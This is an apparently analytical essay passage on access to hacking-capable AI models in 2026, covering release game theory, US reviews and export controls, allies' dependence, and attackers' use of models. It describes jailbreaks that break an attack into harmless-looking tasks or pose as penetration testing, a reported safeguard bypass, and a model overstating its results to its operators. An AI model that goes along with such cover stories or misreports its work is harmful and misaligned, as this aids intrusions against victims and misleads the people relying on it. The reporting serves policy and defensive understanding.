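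OpenAI objected that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Gold's CNN article *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reports that Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said help shouldn't be reserved for the largest companies. This is a good point about organisations such as a small town's water utility. The utility may benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody at Microsoft will check how the utility has set up its own network.

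But OpenAI also decides who can defend themselves with its best tools. It writes the criteria and judges the applications, and it chose Astra's first testers. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The two companies therefore disagreed mostly about how fast to widen access and whom to serve first.

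Restricting who can use a model affects competition among the developers' customers. A security firm with early access can find flaws and build products that its competitors can't. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In the spring, Just Security warned that underfunded schools, hospitals and utilities lacked access, and that European governments were asking why a private American company should make decisions so important to their security. Defenders without special access also had to use models that often refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

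The June expansion and the October application scheme partly address this complaint. Published criteria are fairer than lobbying, and security teams outside the original list can now apply. Still, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it also decides whether to accept rejected applicants who reapply. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Such a body would also have less commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it has commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to favour a wide programme.

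### A release game

A simple game shows when one developer's restriction depends on the other's. Two developers have equally capable models, and each either restricts its model to vetted users or releases it to everyone. In arbitrary units, each earns 3 if both restrict and 4 if both release. If only one releases, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Attackers can use any model that is public. Each developer subtracts h from its earnings for the resulting harm, whoever released the model, because it cares about the victims or fears new regulation. In this first version, a second release adds no further harm.

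With h = 5, the payoffs are as follows, with developer A's first:

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A releases | 1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B restricts, A does better by restricting too (3 instead of 1). If B releases, A does better by releasing (−1 instead of −4). There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both restrict and one in which both release. When B releases, the harm has already happened, so A would lose customers by restricting and protect nobody. The harm h then no longer affects A's decision, much like the shared catastrophe in Tan's model.

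A developer that can't tell what its rival will do has to guess. If it puts the chance of a release at q, it should restrict when

h(1 − q) > 3,

which for h = 5 means that q must be below 40%. A developer that would happily restrict alongside its rival will thus release if it thinks the rival is about as likely to release as not. If h is below 3, releasing is better whatever the rival does. At h = 2, for example, both developers release and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by restricting.

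In practice a second release usually does some extra harm. The second model may be cheaper to use than the first, better at hacking or easier to trick. If its release adds x to the harm, a developer whose rival has already released is still better off restricting when 1 − h > 4 − h − x, or x > 3. The rival's release makes restriction pointless only if attackers can already get nearly everything they want from the rival's model.

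Developers can also release a model publicly with safeguards. Suppose the safeguards reduce the harm to a fraction f of what it would otherwise be, and ignore any extra harm from a second release. With h = 5, a developer whose rival restricts gets 6 − 5f from a safeguarded release, which beats restricting when f is below 0.6. If both release, each gets 4 − 5f, which beats joint restriction only when f is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, each developer is tempted to release, and both end up worse off than if they had both restricted. Mediocre safeguards can therefore undermine restraint that would otherwise have held, by making a release safe enough to be tempting. This temptation also gives developers a reason to overrate their own safeguards.

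### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers that care only about the public good may release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some action alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most members may see this correctly, but it takes only one who doesn't. The chance that at least one of N members acts, when each has a chance p of misjudging, is

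1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Bostrom and colleagues derive each developer's chance of release from the size of the errors developers make when judging a release's value. If a release does one unit of harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, each developer has a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial. With four developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

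Their remedy is for everyone to become more cautious as the group grows. In one example, the action is as likely to be good as bad, and each member's error in estimating the benefit is as large as the typical effect. A member of a pair should then act only if the benefit looks larger than 0.54 units, while in a group of four the threshold is 1 unit. Before trusting its own estimate, a developer following this rule would ask why nobody else had released such a model.

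AI developers' decisions aren't independent, so the chance of a release could be higher or lower than 41%. Developers are likely to make the same mistakes because they read the same published tests and hire from the same small group of experts. The chance would be 10% if all five always judged alike and 50% if their mistakes never coincided.

Developers also respond to each other. If five developers decide independently, the chance that all of them release is one in 100,000. But if one release makes restriction pointless for the others, they could all follow, and the chance that all five release could approach the chance that at least one does. Restraint can spread in the same way when a developer sees that its rivals are holding back.

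The formula gives the chance of a release, which is a problem only if the release is harmful. If wide access helps defenders more than attackers, as OpenAI hopes, the most optimistic developer benefits everyone by releasing its model. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. Many useful things happened because somebody ignored a cautious majority. For a cyber-capable model, though, releasing too widely is harder to undo than being too cautious. A developer that has been too cautious can widen access later, but attackers keep whatever they stole while the model was public.

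### When OpenAI caught up

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios on 7 April that other companies would release models as powerful as Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months. GPT-5.5 went on general sale about two weeks later. AISI's evaluation, published on 30 April, found the two models at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI had concluded the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

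In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2026) stressed that anyone could use the OpenAI model. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user.

In the simplest version of the game, Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview once GPT-5.5 was out. Instead it kept the model restricted, and more than six weeks passed between the launches of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. One likely reason is that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. AISI compared what the models can do, but GPT-5.5 often refuses when a member of the public asks it to write an attack. Mythos Preview without safeguards would have given attackers more help than GPT-5.5 did, so x would have been large. Anthropic also had other models to sell in the meantime, so it lost less by restricting Mythos Preview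 than the payoff table assumes.

The tie also lasted only about two weeks, until AISI reported better results for the newer Mythos Preview (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By keeping the newer version restricted, Anthropic was again withholding an ability that attackers couldn't simply get from OpenAI.

The launch of Fable 5 in June fits the game better. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Pressure from OpenAI may explain the quick change, but Anthropic may also have settled for cruder safeguards than it wanted. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would refuse some legitimate security work. Blocking nearly everything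 that looks like hacking is much easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much harm gets through such safeguards (f in the game). In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat the refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Filters and account monitoring stop some of the rest, but a determined attacker can try many times. Astra's higher refusal rate makes a public release easier to justify, but Astra is also better at hacking, so the requests that get through could do more damage.

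Both companies have so far held back the least restricted versions of their models. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber functions in September, and Anthropic was still reserving its Mythos models for vetted users in early December. This is consistent with the equilibrium in which both restrict, but it involves only two developers. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

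## Governments as customers, gatekeepers and rivals

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided largely by themselves who could use their best hacking models. The US government then began to take part, and its interests conflict. Its agencies want to use the models, both to protect American networks and to get into foreign ones. It also wants a say in who else gets them. And it wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, which is harder if it stops them from selling abroad. The NSA has a conflict of its own because it both defends networks and spies on them, so it has reason to get every flaw fixed but may prefer to keep a few open for spying.

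Public documents cover defence in much more detail than espionage. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told agencies to prioritise defending government systems. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies, the NSA and CISA to find flaws, check them and distribute patches.

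Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early access to new models gives the government a head start in offensive hacking too. That is plausible for any agency that breaks into foreign networks, but the column cites no official who says so.

The government can also be a difficult customer. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

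### The order of 2 June

The order introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of those capabilities and set the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes it, after consulting other officials. A developer can't tell from public information whether its model qualifies, but it can ask the government while the model is still in development.

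A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government would therefore get the model before even vetted users such as the members of Project Glasswing, a detail lost when news reports shorten the rule to 30 days before release, as they often do. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the agencies three days would still comply. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

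The scheme is voluntary. Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made the review compulsory and that a later one allowed 90 days for it. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

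The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day review is large at the current pace of releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would often have lasted longer than the gap between releases. Developers could still launch as often, since they can train one model while agencies test another, but each launch would come later.

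The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both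 models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Reuters obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

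Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery. In the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so the suspension did little to limit them.

These are Anthropic's own tests, though, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. The government could also reasonably have worried that somebody who had found one bypass in three days would soon find a worse one. But according to Anthropic, thousands of hours of testing in the weeks before the launch had found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and nobody had found one by the end of June.

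Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which hinders programmers and defenders.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated access to a model as an export before the letter. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

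### How voluntary is the review?

The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It does not affect export-control law, which developers now know the government is willing to use.

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limited launch, as Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant De Mooy (2026) describes a two-week restricted rollout and suggests that developers comply because resisting would probably be worse for them.

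A rough calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose that refusing a 14-day delay brings a shutdown of 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, with probability p. Suppose also that a day offline after launch costs k times as much as a day's delay before it, because customers have already built the model into their work. Accepting the delay is cheaper when

19kp > 14.

A developer should comply only if it estimates the chance of a shutdown at above 74% when k is 1, or above 25% when k is 3. A few uses of export controls could therefore make a voluntary scheme nearly compulsory.

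The White House finished its framework for the reviews by the 1 August deadline. But it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to Semafor, people familiar with the plan told Politico that it would apply only to American developers' top models.

In September the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. His remark doesn't show whether a review has ever changed a launch.

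The government's civilian testing centre has grown less visible. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear political interference, while others hope the connection will bring more money. A separate White House accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

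### Allies without a frontier developer

Close allies of the United States had some access to the restricted models before the letter of 12 June. Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview and the safeguards on Fable 5, and organisations from more than 15 countries had just joined Project Glasswing. Lutnick's directive, however, did not distinguish between allies and other foreign countries, so a British hospital had the same status as a Chinese ministry.

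American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners. Users abroad regained access to Fable 5, the public model, on 1 July, so for a time allied defenders could use it but not the restricted Mythos 5.

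*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that such dependence is itself a security risk. A decision in Washington may cut a country off from its best defensive tools overnight, while attackers keep using open-weight models or accounts opened under false names. The French president similarly warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

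Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

Building a frontier model would be much harder. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such models. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, or about 150-fold over four years. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing open-weight models domestically, with enough computers to run them, as a cheaper fallback. They estimate this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.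 They also want allies to negotiate guaranteed access to the American models.

Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is stronger for some kinds of defence than for others. A software company trying to find zero-days before attackers do benefits from the best model available, but much daily security work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which patch to install first, doesn't need one. They concede this and add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. The damage they describe from June is lost work, because businesses that relied on the models had to stop in the middle of tasks, but a withdrawal during a serious attack could do more harm.

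### Differential access and export controls

One way to protect allies is differential access, giving trusted defenders better or earlier access than the public and letting them keep it when the government restricts everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski would prioritize allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet users for this kind of access, but their partners have no assurance that the government will let them keep it.

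A guarantee would have drawbacks for Washington. Each additional user gives thieves another route to the models. Allied agencies that receive the models for defence may also use them to spy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency.

Export controls can exempt allies, as an earlier American rule did. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Unlike Lutnick's letter, the rule set a public threshold and treated allies differently from rivals.

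However, the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of hacking ability. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to an estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years and could stay well below a fixed limit. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability directly, but companies can't see the threshold.

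De Mooy proposes a compromise in which the government keeps its tests secret but publishes a simple threshold that triggers a review, much as it did with key lengths when it controlled encryption. The Federation of American Scientists wants published criteria for trusted partners. Either change would let an allied hospital or power company know in advance how the rules would affect it.

Even a well-designed control on access by nationality hurts honest users most. American limits on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s because anybody could copy the software. Access to a hosted model is easier to cut off, but nationality controls can take defensive tools away from an allied power company that states its nationality truthfully, while a spy keeps access by lying to open an account.

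### The security dilemma between Washington and Beijing

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in 1978. A state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too, and both may end up less secure. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when neither side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

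Cyber-capable models come close to that worst case. An American utility would see the clearinghouse that Trump ordered, which the NSA helped found, as a repair service, but Chinese officials may see it as a growing list of ways into Chinese networks.

Suppose those officials see a 30% chance that Washington is preparing attacks rather than only defending itself, and then learn that the NSA gets early access to the best American models. A government would want that access for either purpose, so the news shouldn't change their estimate. But the access would increase the damage they'd suffer if Washington did attack, which gives them a reason to respond.

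Publishing flaws so that everyone can fix them is more reassuring. If a purely defensive government publishes 90% of the flaws it finds and one that is preparing attacks publishes 50%, learning that Washington has published a particular flaw lowers the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 19%.

Unfortunately, outsiders see only the flaws that a government publishes. It could release hundreds of minor ones and keep the three best.

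The security dilemma explains only part of the rivalry, because Jervis was describing states that would be content if they felt safe. The United States and China spy on each other regardless, and Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model in a 2025 espionage campaign. Some of the fear on each side is therefore justified, and better signals wouldn't remove it.

Americans who favor moving fast argue that every month counts. CBS News describes a prevailing belief in the White House that the country must dominate AI and outpace China. AISI estimated that the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows by about 16% a month, so a delay isn't trivial.

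But a 30-day review doesn't delay the government by a month, because its agencies have the model while they test it. The review delays customers and outside defenders, as well as distillation by Chinese companies. The argument works better against a pause in development, but if Beijing reasons the same way and both sides speed up equally, neither gains on the other.

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Lutnick's letter gave that complaint a concrete example. The position also suits China because its companies are trying to catch up. It may not bind Beijing, which has its own export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could keep its companies' future models at home.

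### Calls to restrict Chinese open-weight models

US authorities have so far restricted Chinese models mainly on official systems. The Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek on government devices, and New York and Texas also restrict it, according to R&D World. A bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using models linked to foreign adversaries.

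Woodward and Rogoyski describe protests by American companies in July, after reports that the administration was considering wider limits on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked for rules based on what a model can do and how people use it. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week.

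Both camps have money at stake. DeepSeek charges about $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5, about 34 times as much. A ban would remove a cheaper competitor to the closed developers and raise costs for start-ups that build on open models.

The case for restrictions rests on several claims, some better supported than others. Documents sent to a service in China go to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, which is a good reason to keep such services off government devices. That reason doesn't apply when an American company runs the weights on its own computers. A developer could also deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but showing that one has done so requires tests of particular models, because a model's country of origin isn't enough evidence.

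The evidence that attackers could misuse the models is stronger. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying offensive operations.

This shows that the model is dangerous, but not that an American ban would help. A ban would take the model from American defenders, while attackers abroad could keep using their copies. If Washington pressed its allies into following, they would also lose the fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. A ban could still inconvenience some attackers, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and many users would have to rent them. Rules for the companies that rent out these chips could have much the same effect without taking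 the model from defenders.

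## How state hackers and criminals use models already within reach

Most attackers can't join schemes such as Project Glasswing or Daybreak, but the campaigns revealed in 2025 and 2026 suggest that many don't need to. Some attackers opened ordinary accounts and lied about their work. Others used stolen accounts, or connected a cheap model to free software that ran most of the attack.

### An espionage campaign with Claude

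In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it identified, and alerted the affected organisations and the authorities. In November it published a report that attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

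The hackers built an agent framework around Claude Code and common open-source hacking tools, and chose the targets themselves. Claude then explored the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and by telling Claude it was helping a security firm test defences.

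Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The cover story worked only until the sustained activity exposed the accounts. Anthropic could then cut the hackers off because Claude is a hosted model.

Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the hackers weren't inventing anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let them check the story. Anthropic's announcement also first claimed thousands of requests per second, which the company later corrected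 to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The figure of 80 to 90% is the hardest part to assess. People built the framework, picked the victims and approved the decisive steps, so they probably contributed more to the attack than their share of the steps suggests. But the doubts are about how independently the model worked and how novel the attack was, and they give little reason to think the attack never happened. A company also has little to gain from inventing a story in which spies manipulated its product into helping them.

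Later that month, the security firm Sysdig found similar traces in a smaller case. An attacker used login details left in public storage to gain full control of a company's Amazon cloud account in less than ten minutes, according to Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS*. Sysdig inferred the use of a language model from the style of the code and from made-up details. The attacker tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the victim, and one script pointed to a software repository that doesn't exist. This evidence is circumstantial, since Sysdig saw the results but not the conversation with the model. Once inside, the attacker also started running AI models at the victim's expense.

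### The market in stolen access

Programs usually connect to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that the provider also uses to identify whom to bill. A thief with a working key can use the model at the victim's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant have uncovered a trade in stolen access. Some groups break into companies and take the keys, while others pool stolen access and resell it by subscription.

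One such service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. One of the service's suppliers used a victim's keys for more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The service would need to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay a bill like that itself, which fits Google's view that it can profit only with stolen keys. Its customers put up with outages, which probably happen when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys.

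A stolen key leaves a model's trained refusals in place but weakens the provider's other safeguards. The account belongs to an honest company, so closing it punishes the victim, while the thief moves on to another key. When a reseller sends many customers' requests through one key, the provider also struggles to tell which requests come from the same attacker.

In November 2026, Amazon reported an operation in which AI agents used stolen access keys to find and steal more, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). The agents ran on ARTEX, a free agent framework made for security testing. They searched the internet for poorly protected AI applications, took the keys they found there, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The pooled keys then supplied the computation for the next round of searching.

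The operation ran from 3 October until Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Some of Amazon's decoy systems looked like services for reaching language models, and the requests the agents sent to them contained the agents' working notes, including a list of hundreds of targets. Amazon warned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached every target on the list. It attributed the activity, with only moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China, based on the language of the instructions, the time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. The operators had told the agents to leave out targets in mainland China.

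Whether such an operation can keep itself going depends on two averages. Let c be the cost of the computation needed to find one working key, and v the value of the computation that the thieves get from it before somebody cancels it. The operation pays for itself when

v > c.

If a stolen key has a daily spending limit, it is worth at most that limit times the number of days before its owner cancels it. Suppose finding a key costs $200. A key with a limit of $50 a day that lasts three days is worth at most $150, so a search that finds only such keys loses money. A single key with no limit could pay for thousands of searches. The companies that own the keys could therefore make the thefts unprofitable without anybody catching the thieves, but only if most of them set limits.

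### An attack framework without a model

In March 2026, attackers' use of AI agents was still limited to early experiments and "not yet observed at scale", according to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026). Four months later, a Chinese developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation has people try to break into its own systems.

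ARTEX has no model of its own. The operator connects one and describes the goal in ordinary language. Several agents then plan the attack, run existing hacking tools, keep track of the systems they discover and write a report. According to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), Microsoft warned that because ARTEX works with almost any model, no single provider can contain it with safeguards or see all its activity. An operator who meets too many refusals can connect a different model.

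Attackers using ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, have mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common. They were capable enough, cost little and showed no noticeable resistance when the operator presented the job as a penetration test. This finding comes from installations that researchers could examine, and a careful intelligence service would try to hide its own. There are exceptions. The security firm CrowdStrike said that the suspect in attacks on South Korean financial institutions had allegedly used ARTEX with Claude Code, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

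In the South Korean attacks, which the FBI describes as financially motivated, the intruders stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Spies also use ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists six groups that Microsoft said in November had added it to their tools. Two are North Korean, and another is Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies. CrowdStrike found that a group connected to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*.

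By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control pages from which operators direct the agents, open to the internet. The FBI thinks the total number of installations is much higher, since many are behind firewalls. Some of the exposed consoles may belong to security testers, who also use ARTEX. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reports that the search company Censys counted 1,465 machines with exposed consoles and found another common attack tool on only about 10% of them. Attackers could still be using the other 90%, since they may need nothing besides ARTEX.

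The agents' main advantage is speed. Help Net Security reported that some intruders went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours, and that in one case an agent took five minutes to go from searching for exposed passwords to stealing data. These are the fastest successful attacks, so a typical attempt may take far longer or fail. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop attacks this fast. Speed also lets a small group attack many organisations at once.

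### How many ConnectWise customers did the hackers reach?

The largest known ARTEX campaign began with a single supplier, ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service had standing permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems. In October 2026, Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used credentials stolen from that service to try to get into the customers' tenants, which are their separate parts of Microsoft 365.

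Accounts differ on what happened to more than 2,250 of these tenants. The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" them, and CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group had used ARTEX "to reach" them. But Microsoft's own post of 21 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), says only that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". The figure therefore counts targets, and Microsoft added that most of the group's targeting had failed.

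Many attempts succeeded. The security firm Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. By the next day, it had found activity from the attackers' address at nearly 1,000 tenants, including successful sign-ins at more than 300, Tom's Hardware reported. If all of these 300 were among Microsoft's 2,250, the attackers got into at least one in eight. The number could be higher, because Huntress may not have seen every affected customer. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers took data.

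Microsoft gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute in its sentence about the 2,250 tenants. The same figure is given as the peak rate of a separate attack a few days earlier, in which the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. More than 151,000 of those guesses failed and none succeeded, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The stolen ConnectWise credentials worked far better at a much lower rate, with slightly over 200 sign-ins in nearly four minutes.

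It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to that success. Huntress saw the attackers go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like a script working through a list. A simple program could have done this. The agents probably helped more after the sign-in, when the attackers had to find out what each tenant contained and how to keep their access. But the decisive advantage was a set of credentials that hundreds of organisations already trusted.

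### The failed withdrawal

On 8 October, after reports of abuse, Autumn-27 denied responsibility for the crimes in a statement and took the code off GitHub. By then ARTEX had been public for more than two months, and other developers had copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reported that the firm Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by late November. The number of ARTEX servers had risen sharply in early November, several weeks after the code was taken down.

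TechRadar reported that attackers have used AntiFox, which another Chinese developer built from an early version of ARTEX, to look for passwords and get into cloud accounts. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a version called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

The withdrawal may still have had some effect, because newcomers lost the obvious place to get the code and users of old copies no longer get the original developer's updates. But people who already had the tool could keep it, just as they could keep a downloaded open-weight model. A framework is also easier to copy than a large model, because it is ordinary code and doesn't need expensive chips of its own.

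### Reported breaches at US agencies

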